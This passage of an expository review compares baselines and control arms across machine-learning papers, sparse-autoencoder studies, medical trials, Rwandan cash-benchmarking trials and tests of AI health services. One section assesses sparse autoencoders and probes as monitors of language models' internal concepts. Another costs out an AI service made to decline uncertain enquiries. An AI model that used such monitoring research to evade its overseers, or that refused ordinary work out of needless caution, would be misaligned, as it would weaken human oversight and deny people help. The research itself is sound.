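Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, list 44 practices that can make results misleading. They distinguish "baseline hacking", or choosing weak rivals, from "baseline nerfing", or choosing a strong rival and then handicapping it, for example by tuning its settings less carefully. As an example of a weak choice, they cite Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3 with GPT-4 at launch, although the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was available. Their list also covers handicaps during testing. When Google launched Gemini, it reported a maths score based on a majority vote over 32 attempts alongside a GPT-4 Turbo score from a prompt with five worked examples.

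Someone who knows the field can tell from the list of baselines that a strong one is missing. A handicapped baseline is harder to spot because the problem is in the settings, which a paper may not report. Both problems occur in the fluid articles. Some use an inefficient solver, which is a weak baseline, and others handicap an efficient solver by running it at needlessly high precision. Most of the 35 articles that broke only the accuracy rule therefore included a reasonable baseline but used it badly.

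Leech and colleagues class the choice of weak baselines as deliberate and poor tuning as plausibly accidental. McGreivy and Hakim's fluid review suggests that weak choices can be accidental too. They attribute these choices partly to machine-learning researchers' lack of expertise in numerical methods, and say that even specialists find it hard to predict which solver will do best on a given equation. A strawman baseline chosen by accident misleads readers as much as a deliberate one. McGreivy and Hakim advise authors to consult an expert, explain how they chose the baselines and admit any remaining doubt.

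The list also includes the "superfluous cog", a part that doesn't improve performance but lets researchers claim novelty. It often stays in the design because nobody runs the ablation.

### Sparse autoencoders against prompts and probes

AI safety researchers have had this kind of dispute over sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a concept, such as baseball or deception. A monitor could then check whether a feature is active, and a developer could steer the model by strengthening one.

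*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, using 500 concepts at each of four places inside the models. In the steering test, each method had to make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated the answers on use of the concept, relevance and fluency, giving a combined score from 0 to 2. In the detection test, each method had to pick out texts that contained the concept. Its score was the chance that it ranked a text with the concept above one without it.

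| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (guessing = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe, a simple classifier trained on internal activity | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
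| Counting words in the text | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting did far better than the other methods at steering. On detection, labelled examples brought the sparse autoencoder close to the other methods, but word counts did almost as well without using the model's internals. Wu and colleagues explain that word counts exploit regularities in the test texts, which a language model wrote. Without that baseline, a reader might have taken the autoencoder's score of 0.917 as good evidence that its features track concepts.

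Later work improved the steering results by choosing features differently. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that most of the gap closes when researchers pick features by their influence on the model's output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and came close to the LoRA score but not to the prompting score. However, they took the LoRA score from Wu and colleagues' paper and did not rerun LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, so LoRA might have too.

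Jørgensen and Hansen also remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train language models to follow instructions. For an engineer who wants a model to talk about baseball, that training is a good reason to use a prompt, so the comparison is fair. But prompting can't show a researcher whether a feature represents baseball, so the comparison is irrelevant for that purpose. Wu and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which is that a test with ordinary instructions doesn't show how well a prompt holds up when users try to override it.

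On monitoring, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested what sparse autoencoders add to existing tools in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). For each of 113 classification tasks, they used validation data to pick the best of several ordinary methods, then repeated the choice with sparse-autoencoder probes among the candidates. With plenty of data, they picked a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered average performance on the test data. Including them also gave no meaningful improvement when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

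The same study shows how omitting one baseline can create an apparent advance. When every method read only the last token (roughly, the last word) of a text, the sparse-autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of data sets. The probes won on 19.6% when they pooled information from the whole text and the baselines still read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the baselines pool information too, the figure fell to 8.7%.

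Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran an ablation that removed much of the learning. They fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or let them move only a limited distance from a random start, and trained the rest. Compared with full training, these restricted versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits to the model. High scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that training has found meaningful features. The measures themselves are also a problem, since a better autoencoder might not score much higher on them.

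### The cost of safety and the choice between safe designs

In the steering test, Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made models worse at following instructions, whichever method they used. AI safety researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, meaning the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system safer. Measuring it requires an unsafe baseline, ideally an ablation, which is the same system without the safety measure.

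Suppose the developer makes the new design more cautious, so that it declines enquiries it is unsure about. This lowers the share of enquiries it resolves by 3 points, from 74% to 71%. Making the older model with the default prompt more cautious lowers its share by only 1 point, from 61% to 60%. If the two cautious systems are equally safe, the agency should still choose the new design, because its share is 11 points higher.

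The taxes are misleading here because each has a different baseline. If both were measured against the same unsafe design, they would rank the two cautious designs correctly, because a shared reference cancels out, as it does with regret when every value is known. A comparison with an unsafe design measures how much is lost by making a system safe, which matters to someone deciding whether to require the safety measure or predicting whether competitors will adopt it. An agency that has already decided to buy a safe system needs a comparison with other safe systems. It also needs to measure how safe each one is, since a design that is barely more cautious than before can easily have a low tax.

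### When the best rival is out of reach

The strongest competing model may belong to a company that gives outsiders no access. The developer making the comparison can then quote a published score if the test and settings match, or limit the claim to the models that were available. Even when outsiders have access, scores can go out of date because companies change their models without announcing it. Leech and colleagues cite a collection of 63 commercial AI services, more than 60% of which changed substantially in performance over time, so a score for such a service should include the date it was measured.

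If fully testing a rival would take too much time or computing, a partial test is better than none. Wu and colleagues ran full fine-tuning on only the first 20 of their 500 concepts, and reported this. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues limited fine-tuning to three days, which allowed one model only five passes through the data. The limit may have handicapped that model, but a laboratory with similar resources would face it too.

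A baseline designed for a different task can lose for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues left CPA out of their test on unseen genes for this reason. McGreivy and Hakim warn about general-purpose solvers, which give up speed to handle many equations and are therefore easier to beat with a network trained on one. If engineers use a general-purpose solver for the task, though, it belongs in the comparison, along with a note about what it was designed for and a specialised solver.

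Long lists of baselines are a burden for small teams, because every serious rival takes time to set up and tune. But the baselines that so badly undermined claims in single-cell biology were a sum and an average, which take almost no effort to run. A small team can usually manage a trivial predictor and an ablation. If it has time for only one strong rival, it should choose the one its readers would otherwise use, and claim only to have beaten that. Journals could make this easier. McGreivy and Hakim argue that poor testing can be a reason to reject a paper, but failing to beat a baseline should not be. If it is, a team that adds a strong rival makes its own paper more likely to be rejected.

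## Choosing the control arm in medical and public-policy trials

A weak control arm in a medical trial misleads readers, as a weak baseline does in a machine-learning paper, but it also gives some patients a worse treatment than they could have had outside the trial. The main international guidance on choosing a control arm is *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), which set common standards for drug regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States. The FDA guidance mentioned earlier is the American edition of the same text.

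The table lists the main options. The two that matter most to people who run hospitals or spend public money are usual care and spending the same money on something else. Anyone testing an AI service faces the same choice.

| Control arm | Question the trial answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Are people better off with the treatment than without it? | Whether the treatment or people's expectations made the difference |
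| Placebo, a dummy treatment that looks the same | Does the treatment itself do anything? | Whether other treatments do more |
| Usual care, meaning whatever people get now | Would the treatment improve on current practice? | Whether current practice is any good |
| Best available treatment | Is the treatment an advance? | If the two tie, whether either of them worked |
| A different use of the same money | Is this a better way to spend the budget than that one? | Whether a third use would be better still |

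ICH also discusses control groups from outside the trial, such as patients a hospital treated some years earlier. Such groups, when untreated, tend to do worse than similar groups in randomised trials, which makes the new treatment look better than it is. ICH would therefore limit outside control groups to diseases with a highly predictable course and treatments with dramatic effects.

### Real uncertainty and the case for placebos

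Mann and Djulbegovic (2012) write in *Comparator bias*, an essay for the James Lind Library, that a trial should compare treatments only when patients and doctors are substantially uncertain which is preferable. Researchers call this condition equipoise, or the uncertainty principle. It protects patients, because nobody knowingly accepts a worse treatment by joining. It also keeps the trial informative, because doctors learn nothing about which treatment to use from a win over one that everyone knew was worse.

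The right control arm therefore depends on what people know at the time. In 1946 the British Medical Research Council planned a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin for lung tuberculosis. No controlled trial had shown any existing treatment to be useful, and patients often recovered with bed rest alone, so bed rest was a fair control.

Placebos are harder to justify once an effective treatment exists. Mann and Djulbegovic cite a review of 102 trials of biologic drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, 81 of which used a placebo. In the trials of patients with highly active disease, about 9,200 of the 13,100 people in control arms went without treatments that might have helped them.

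ICH agrees that a placebo is generally wrong when an existing treatment prevents death or lasting harm. For less serious conditions, it accepts placebos even if some patients suffer discomfort, as long as patients know about the alternatives and nobody pressures them to take part.

Its main argument for placebos concerns what a trial can detect. Suppose a trial compares a new antidepressant with an old one, and half of each group recovers. The drugs may work equally well. But many people with depression improve on a placebo, and even effective antidepressants often fail to beat one, so perhaps neither drug had any effect in this trial. ICH uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective one. If one drug beats the other, the trial had that ability, but a tie doesn't show whether it did. Careless work also makes a tie more likely,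 because if patients in both groups forget their pills, their results will look alike. The problem is worst in non-inferiority trials, which aim only to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. A chain of such trials can also gradually lower the standard that new drugs have to meet.

A trial comparing a new antidepressant with an old one can include a placebo as a third arm. If the old drug beats the placebo, the trial can detect an effective drug, so a tie between the old drug and the new one is informative. The placebo group can be smaller than the other two, so that fewer patients go without treatment. When the existing treatment saves lives, researchers can give it to everyone and randomly add either the new drug or a placebo. This design shows whether the new drug is worth adding, but not whether it could replace the old one.

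Still, a placebo trial isn't a good basis for calling a drug preferable to other drugs. ICH says such a trial gives little useful information about comparative effectiveness unless it also has an active control, meaning another drug known to work. Comparing results from separate placebo trials isn't a reliable substitute, because the trials may have had quite different conditions.

### How often cancer trials use weak control arms

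Hilal and colleagues (2019) examined the randomised trials behind 95 FDA approvals of cancer drugs between 2013 and 2018. *Reporting of Physicians' or Investigators' Choice of Treatment in Oncology* (Olivier, Haslam and Prasad, 2022) reports that 16 of those approvals (17%) were based on trials with suboptimal control arms.

China has a similar problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials*, studied 453 late-stage trials of cancer drugs that Chinese ethics boards approved from 2016 to 2021. They counted a control arm as suboptimal if the treatment guidelines available at the time did not recommend the control treatment or ranked another treatment above it. One trial gave control patients with a type of breast cancer chemotherapy and a placebo, although the guideline preferred drugs that target a protein called HER2.

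By this standard, 60 of the 453 trials (13%) had a suboptimal control arm. This count is fairly lenient, because Zhang and colleagues excused another 24 trials in which US regulators had approved the control treatment, or American or later Chinese guidelines recommended it. Including those would raise the share to 19%. The problem was more common in trials that recruited only in China (20%) than in international ones (8%), and it affected 31% of trials of adjuvant therapy, which is given after surgery to stop a cancer returning.

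Zhang and colleagues report that 18,610 participants were at risk of suboptimal treatment. That figure covers everyone these trials enrolled or planned to enrol in mainland China, including those who got the new drug, so fewer patients received a weak control treatment.

The evidence here that suboptimal control arms produce more positive results is thin. All 12 trials with a suboptimal control arm and published results were positive, compared with 78 of the other 93 (84%). If the control arm made no difference, all 12 would still be positive about one time in eight.

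### Ways of weakening a control arm

The simplest way to make a new drug look better is to compare it with an inferior one. Mann and Djulbegovic give the example of atenolol, a drug for high blood pressure. Three of four large industry-sponsored trials of newer drugs used it as the control, although earlier research had found it inferior to a low dose of a diuretic, another standard treatment. A placebo control can have the same effect. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, a review of drugs for advanced prostate cancer, argues that two important trials probably overestimated how much the drugs extend life, because many control patients received a placebo when they could have had a modestly effective active treatment.

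A good drug at the wrong dose also makes a weak control. Too low a dose makes the new drug look more effective, as in some trials of newer arthritis drugs against older ones, while too high a dose makes the new drug's side effects look milder. Three companies sponsored eight trials that compared newer antipsychotics with an older one, haloperidol, at a fixed dose of 20 mg a day. The patients on haloperidol predictably had more of the movement problems that the drug causes.

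According to ICH, a trial in which a new drug beats an underdosed control still shows that the new drug works, provided that the control did no harm, but it doesn't show that the new drug is better than the control drug. That claim requires suitable patients and a proper dose and schedule. Including patients who have already failed to respond to the control drug favours the new one, because they will probably fail to respond again.

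A trial can also miss a harm when the control treatment causes the same harm. In a trial programme with about 34,700 arthritis patients, etoricoxib caused no more heart and circulation problems than diclofenac, but critics pointed out that diclofenac has much the same risks as drugs of etoricoxib's class. Mann and Djulbegovic cite a pooled analysis in which patients on drugs of this class had 0.92 times as many vascular events as patients on diclofenac, which is consistent with no difference, but 1.57 times as many as patients on naproxen. The apparent safety of these drugs therefore depends on which older painkiller researchers choose as the control.

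Some trials let each patient's doctor choose the control treatment. Olivier and colleagues warn that this "physician's choice" can be restricted, and that reports may describe the restriction ambiguously. If the best drug isn't on the permitted list, no one in the control arm can get it.

The last weakness is in the treatment control patients can get after the main comparison is over. Cancer researchers usually test a drug first in patients who have run out of other options. If it works, they test it as a first treatment. The practical question is then whether to give the drug now or later, so control patients need to be able to get it when their disease progresses. If they can't, the trial compares getting the drug now with never getting it.

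Targeted Oncology's *Postprogression Access to Effective Targeted Therapy Tied to OS Benefit* (2026) describes an analysis, led by the oncologist Daniel Araujo, of 52 such trials in lung, breast and prostate cancer. On average, 66% of control patients received further treatment after their disease progressed, and only 42% received a drug of the class being tested. Some of the other 58% may have been too ill for more treatment, rather than denied a drug they could have used.

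In trials of targeted drugs, which act on particular molecules in cancer cells, the survival benefit tended to be smaller where more control patients later got a drug of the same class. The correlation was moderate (about 0.45) and of borderline statistical significance. The pattern did not appear for immunotherapy or across all 52 trials together. Araujo regards the result as a hypothesis to test. The result suggests that part of the apparent benefit of early targeted treatment comes from comparison with control patients who never got such a drug.

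### The antipsychotic trials

A sponsor who chooses the dose, the patients and the wording of the report can help its own drug in many small ways. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) studied what happened when makers of newer antipsychotics paid for trials against each other's products. They found 42 reports of head-to-head trials, 33 of them with industry funding.

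Two doctors who didn't know the sponsors read the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials, with the drugs' names replaced by "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", and rated which drug each abstract favoured. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of the 30 (90%). The results for a given pair of drugs therefore tended to reverse with the sponsor. When olanzapine was compared with risperidone, olanzapine generally did better if its maker, Eli Lilly, paid for the trial, and risperidone generally did better if its maker, Janssen, paid.

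The doctors rated abstracts, not patients' results, and their six-point scale had no neutral score. If an abstract described the drugs as about equal, the doctors still had to decide which one it presented more favourably. Some of the 27 wins may therefore reflect the wording more than any difference between the drugs.

Heres and colleagues also read the full reports for signs of bias. Several competitors' trials allowed up to 10 or 12 mg of risperidone a day, although studies in the mid-1990s had found that the best range was 4 to 8 mg and that movement problems were more common at higher doses. Risperidone's own maker used 2 to 6 mg in some of its trials. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20 mg. Few reports said whether the trial had excluded patients for whom the comparison drug had already failed. Heres and colleagues stress that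 most of these biases were subtle and that they could not prove any had changed a result.

Later research points to a different main cause. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same combinations of antidepressants or antipsychotics but had different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that only Effexor's maker funded, but in one of the three trials with other funding. Overall, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved.

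Most of the gap arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did badly were less likely to be published. Doses, trial lengths and patients' characteristics did not explain it. The gap was smaller after medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes a missing result easier to notice.

In a separate analysis, Oostrom found that companies do select worse comparison drugs. The 49% leaves out any advantage from that choice, because she held the drugs in each comparison fixed to isolate the effect of funding. A reader of a sponsored trial therefore needs to check whether the comparison drug was a strong one and whether other trials of the same two drugs went unpublished.

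The drugs in Heres and colleagues' title may have a consistent order, although the circle in the title looks like the circular preferences discussed earlier. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone and quetiapine did, and risperidone did better than quetiapine.

The differences may matter less in ordinary care. *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics* (Johnsen and Jørgensen, 2008) reviewed ten trials that imitated normal practice, and most found no difference in how well the newer drugs relieved psychosis. Patients with long-term illness tended to stay on olanzapine longer, but it also caused more metabolic side effects, such as weight gain. The sponsor's advantage may also depend on the measure. *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials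 comparing antipsychotic drugs in schizophrenia biased?* found that trials did not on average favour the sponsor's drug when the measure was how many patients stopped treatment for any reason.

### Cash as the control arm in Rwanda

For a government or an aid agency, the main question is often whether the money would do more good elsewhere, which drug trials rarely test. One way to find out is to give a comparison group cash of equal cost, a method researchers call cash benchmarking. McIntosh and Zeitlin (2021), in *Cash versus Kind*, used it to test a child-nutrition programme in Rwanda, which they also compared with no programme.

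The programme, Gikuriro, taught families about nutrition, farming and hygiene, gave out seeds and small livestock, and set up savings groups. USAID, then the US government's aid agency, funded it for poor households with young children or pregnant women. The researchers randomly assigned 248 villages:

| Villages | What eligible households were offered | Cost per eligible household |
|---|---|---|
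| 74 | No programme | $0 |
| 74 | Nutrition programme | $124 |
| 22 | Small cash transfer | $54 |
| 22 | Medium cash transfer | $96 |
| 22 | Larger cash transfer | $121 |
| 34 | Very large cash transfer | $517 |

These are the donor's costs, including overheads, averaged over all eligible households whether or not they took part. Cash had lower overheads. In the cash arm that cost the donor $145 per recipient household, each household received $117. The nutrition programme cost $142 per participating household, and a family that attended every part received training and goods worth about $70.

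Matching the costs was difficult because nobody knows exactly what a programme costs until it is over. A researcher who guesses $119 in advance and pays everyone that amount will have an unequal comparison if the true figure is $124. McIntosh and Zeitlin instead randomised the size of the transfer around their best guess, waited for the final accounts, and used the different sizes to estimate what cash would have achieved at exactly the programme's cost. Leaving out adjustments for households' starting positions and other characteristics, their equation is

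Y = a + δ_T × T + δ_G × G + γ × (t − C)

Y is an outcome such as consumption, meaning what a household uses up in a period. T is 1 in villages with either cash or the programme and 0 elsewhere, and G is 1 only in programme villages. C is the programme's cost and t is the cost of the cash transfer in that village. Outside the cash villages, the last term is set at zero. The equation then predicts:

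- a with no programme;
- a + δ_T + γ × (t − C) with cash that costs t;
- a + δ_T with cash that costs exactly C, because the last term disappears;
- a + δ_T + δ_G with the nutrition programme.

The difference between the last two is δ_G, which measures how much better or worse the programme did than cash of equal cost, even if no village received exactly that amount. The method assumes that each extra dollar of cash has the same effect, but the programme's cost of $124 is very close to the $121 cash arm, and most results held when McIntosh and Zeitlin fitted curves or left out one of the cash arms.

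About a year later, how well the programme seemed to have worked depended on the control arm. Compared with no programme, it had raised savings by 109% but had no clear effect on any of the main outcomes (consumption, wealth, dietary variety, child growth and anaemia). An official who cared mostly about savings could have called it a success.

Compared with cash of equal cost, the programme left households with about 19% lower consumption, fewer assets and more debt, but higher savings. There was no clear difference in diet or child growth. Neither the programme nor equal-cost cash had a clear effect on consumption compared with no programme, as Innovations for Poverty Action's *Benchmarking a WASH and Nutrition Program to Cash in Rwanda* also notes. This is possible because two effects can each be too uncertain to distinguish from zero and still be clearly different from each other.

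The savings result looks less impressive given that the cash recipients cut their debts by 73%. The programme's savings groups typically paid about 5% interest a year, while loans cost from 22% to more than 60%. A household that put $10 into savings would earn 50 cents in a year, but one that repaid $10 of debt would avoid at least $2.20 in interest.

The very large transfer leads to yet another conclusion. It increased the variety of people's diets by 12% and slightly improved child growth, which the nutrition programme had aimed for but not clearly achieved. Child deaths were also lower, at 2 among 1,200 children compared with 13 among 2,596 in villages with no programme, but there were too few deaths to rely on this difference. The transfer also cost about four times as much per household, so a fixed budget would reach only about a quarter as many families. The trial can't determine whether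 it is fairer to give a large benefit to a few households or a small one to many.

McIntosh and Zeitlin repeated the exercise with job training in *Benchmarking a Workforce Training Program Against Cash* (2020), a trial of 1,848 poor and underemployed young Rwandans. Compared with no programme, the training increased productive hours, raised savings by 60%, more than doubled productive assets and improved reported well-being. Cash of equal cost improved income, consumption, assets and well-being more than the training did, and the training did better only on business knowledge.

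The costs matched less closely this time. The researchers expected the training to cost $464 per person, but it cost $332, 16% below the cheapest cash arm. They therefore had to extend their line below the amounts anyone had received. This is risky because larger transfers did little more than smaller ones, and McIntosh and Zeitlin suggest that even the smallest was enough to get people over some barrier. If a slightly smaller transfer would not have been enough, the estimate for equal-cost cash is too favourable.

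### Objections to cash as a universal benchmark

Cash helps only if people can buy what they need. It won't get a child vaccinated where there is no clinic, and McIntosh and Zeitlin cite evidence that poor households in remote places may prefer food to money when local markets run short. A large amount of cash can also push up food prices where supplies are limited, and a trial that surveys only the recipients would miss the harm to neighbours who received nothing.

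It would also miss benefits to neighbours. If one family builds a latrine, others nearby may fall ill less often, but a family deciding how to spend a transfer has little reason to count that benefit. In Rwanda, the nutrition programme improved health knowledge across whole villages, while cash of equal cost did not. This is a good argument for sanitation or vaccination programmes, but a weaker one for training that mainly benefits the person who attends.

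The choice of outcome can also favour cash. People who receive money usually spend it, so cash has an advantage on any measure of spending or assets. Food aid tends to increase total calories more than cash does, while cash tends to increase dietary variety more, so which is better depends on whether the problem is hunger or a poor diet. A government might reasonably care more about children's growth than about a household's furniture, although recipients who choose furniture may understand their needs better than the government does.

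Timing is another difficulty. The nutrition trial lasted 13 months, and because the programme was slow to start, households had only eight or nine months of it, compared with about 12 months of cash. The benefits of teaching parents about nutrition could take years to appear. But evidence on the long-term effects of cash is mixed, so a longer trial would not necessarily favour the programme. A slow start is also a disadvantage in itself, because families have to wait for help.

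Even the cash arm was not purely cash, because recipients also got a leaflet about child nutrition. McIntosh and Zeitlin think strong local officials in Rwanda may have steered more of the spending towards children than would happen elsewhere, so the same transfer might have a different result in another country.

Supporters of cash benchmarking compare cash to an index fund, a cheap investment that follows the whole market. An investor who pays a fund manager expects to do better than the index, and a donor who pays for trainers and offices should expect to do better than cash. Officials then have to explain why a more complicated programme is worth its overheads, and missing markets or benefits to neighbours can be good reasons.

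A programme that outperforms giving people cash may still do less good than a vaccine or a better nutrition programme. And if the law stops a health ministry from handing out money, the ministry learns more from a trial that compares the programme with whatever it would otherwise fund.

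## Choosing what an AI service is tested against

How well an AI service works depends partly on the people who use it. Patients or claimants have to describe their problem, and someone has to read the answer and decide whether to follow it. Testing the model without these people is cheaper, but the result may not hold for the service. Researchers make four kinds of comparison, and readers often mistake the result of one for that of another.

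| Comparison | Version for the benefits agency | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone against people | The new design and trained staff answer the same written enquiries | Whether the model could do the work if every enquiry arrived complete |
| People with the model against people without it | Staff with the new design on their screens against staff without it | Whether to give the model to staff |
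| The new model against an older or cheaper one | The new design against the older model with the careful prompt | Which model to buy, once the agency has decided to use one |
| The service against what people would otherwise get | Claimants sent to the new design against claimants left with the phone line and the website | Whether to open the service |

### Medical advice for the public

Language models often do well alone. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a blinded comparison, using real emergency cases, in which an OpenAI model outperformed senior doctors at every diagnostic stage measured. But that doesn't show that patients would be better off with the model.

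Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read one or two of ten invented medical scenarios, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose a next step, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as controls, whatever sources they would normally use at home. Most controls used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

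| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average of three | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their normal sources | 1.76 times the odds of people using the models | no significant difference from people using the models |

If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, an odds ratio of 1.76 in the controls' favor would mean that about 47% of the controls did, which is about 1.4 times the chatbot users' share, not 1.76 times.

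The three rows support different claims. A developer could truthfully advertise that the models name a relevant condition 95% of the time. A health service deciding whether to send patients to these chatbots should look at the other two rows, where people were worse at naming conditions with a chatbot than with their normal sources, and no better at choosing what to do.

The trial can't show whether a chatbot is better than no help, because every group had some help. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* accurately describes the controls as people "given no AI at all", but a reader could easily forget that they had the internet.

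Bean and colleagues also examined at what stage correct answers were lost. In 16 of the 30 conversations they read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Users were also poor at telling which of the chatbots' suggestions were correct. About 34% of those suggestions were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions in users' final answers.

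Tests without real users did not predict these failures. A model could score over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which its users scored below 20%. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

The trial ran in the autumn of 2024, so the models it tested were much weaker than those people use now. Better models might ask for missing symptoms, but a higher score when given the full scenario would not show that they do.

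*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result from a trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed three written cases. Students with GPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students who could use anything except language models and 71.6% for GPT-4o alone. The researchers supplied a standard prompt and made students start again if they hadn't entered the whole case, which removed the step where members of the public had lost so much information. The trial therefore shows what a model can add after someone has collected the facts.

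It also gave the GPT-4o group an advantage, because those students attempted each case twice, first without GPT-4o and then with it, while the controls had one attempt. In one case, 73.5% of the GPT-4o group had the right diagnosis before consulting the model, compared with 55.9% of the controls. GPT-4o usually got this case wrong, and only 52.9% of the group had the right diagnosis after using it.

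### The Kenyan primary-care trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a model with health workers and real patients in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients there. The researchers randomly divided 103 officers into two groups that used the same electronic records system. For 52 of the officers, the system also sent their notes to GPT-4o and displayed its advice with a green, yellow or red signal. The other 51 worked as usual, so the comparison isolates what the model adds to ordinary care in these clinics.

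The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients analysed in the model group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The raw odds ratio is about 1.08, slightly against the model, but after adjustment for clinic and officer it is 0.77, in the model's favour.

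The two figures can differ this much because the clinics contributed patients very unevenly to the two groups. The researchers randomised officers, not patients. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the model group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect.

| Clinic | Failures without the model | Failures with the model |
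|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

At each clinic, the failure rate is a fifth lower with the model, but the overall rate is higher with the model because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. Something similar probably happened in Kenya, where the estimates favoured the model at 14 of the 16 clinics, although each clinic's estimate was very uncertain.

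Even the adjusted result doesn't establish a benefit, because its 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, the value for no effect. In absolute terms, the model might prevent 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one extra. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller improvement.

The model did improve the officers' notes, in that expert reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in notes from the model group. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the reviewers may partly have been rating GPT-4o's writing. The model's advice could also help only when officers followed it. The experts rated 92% of a sample of red-alert advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only a fifth of those cases.

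The control arm was usual care at a company that already audits its clinics and gives officers feedback. The same model might help more in clinics with less support, because usual care is a weaker baseline there.

### Comparing one model with another

A hospital that has already decided to use a language model needs to know which one to choose. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers, but all three models sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was. The paper concludes that its results don't establish that patients can safely use these models without supervision, so a hospital could still be right to use none of them.

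The ranking of the models can also change when people use them. In Bean and colleagues' trial, Command R+ scored lowest at naming conditions when tested alone. In conversations with users, it mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models did, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but a hospital shouldn't assume that the model that scores best alone will have the most successful users.

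When an old and a new version of a service run side by side, users may choose between them. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations* analyses 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a symptom-checking website where visitors could pick a structured questionnaire or a newer chat version with a language model. If worried people are more likely to pick the chat, the two versions will have different results even if they give the same advice. Assigning visitors at random would remove this problem.

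### Separating a chatbot's content from its attention

Suppose a trial gives half of its patients a chatbot for low mood and the other half a leaflet, and the chatbot group improves more. The chatbot may have taught useful techniques. But unlike the leaflet, it also answered at any hour, seemed sympathetic and probably led patients to expect an improvement. The trial can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the techniques.

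Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, plan to review how researchers have dealt with this problem. They argue that a control may need to match the chatbot's appearance, notifications and level of interaction, as well as the time and attention it gives. In the low-mood trial, the control could be a second chatbot that talks about hobbies just as warmly but teaches no techniques. Such a control is hard to design because friendly conversation might itself improve someone's mood and hide a real benefit of the techniques.

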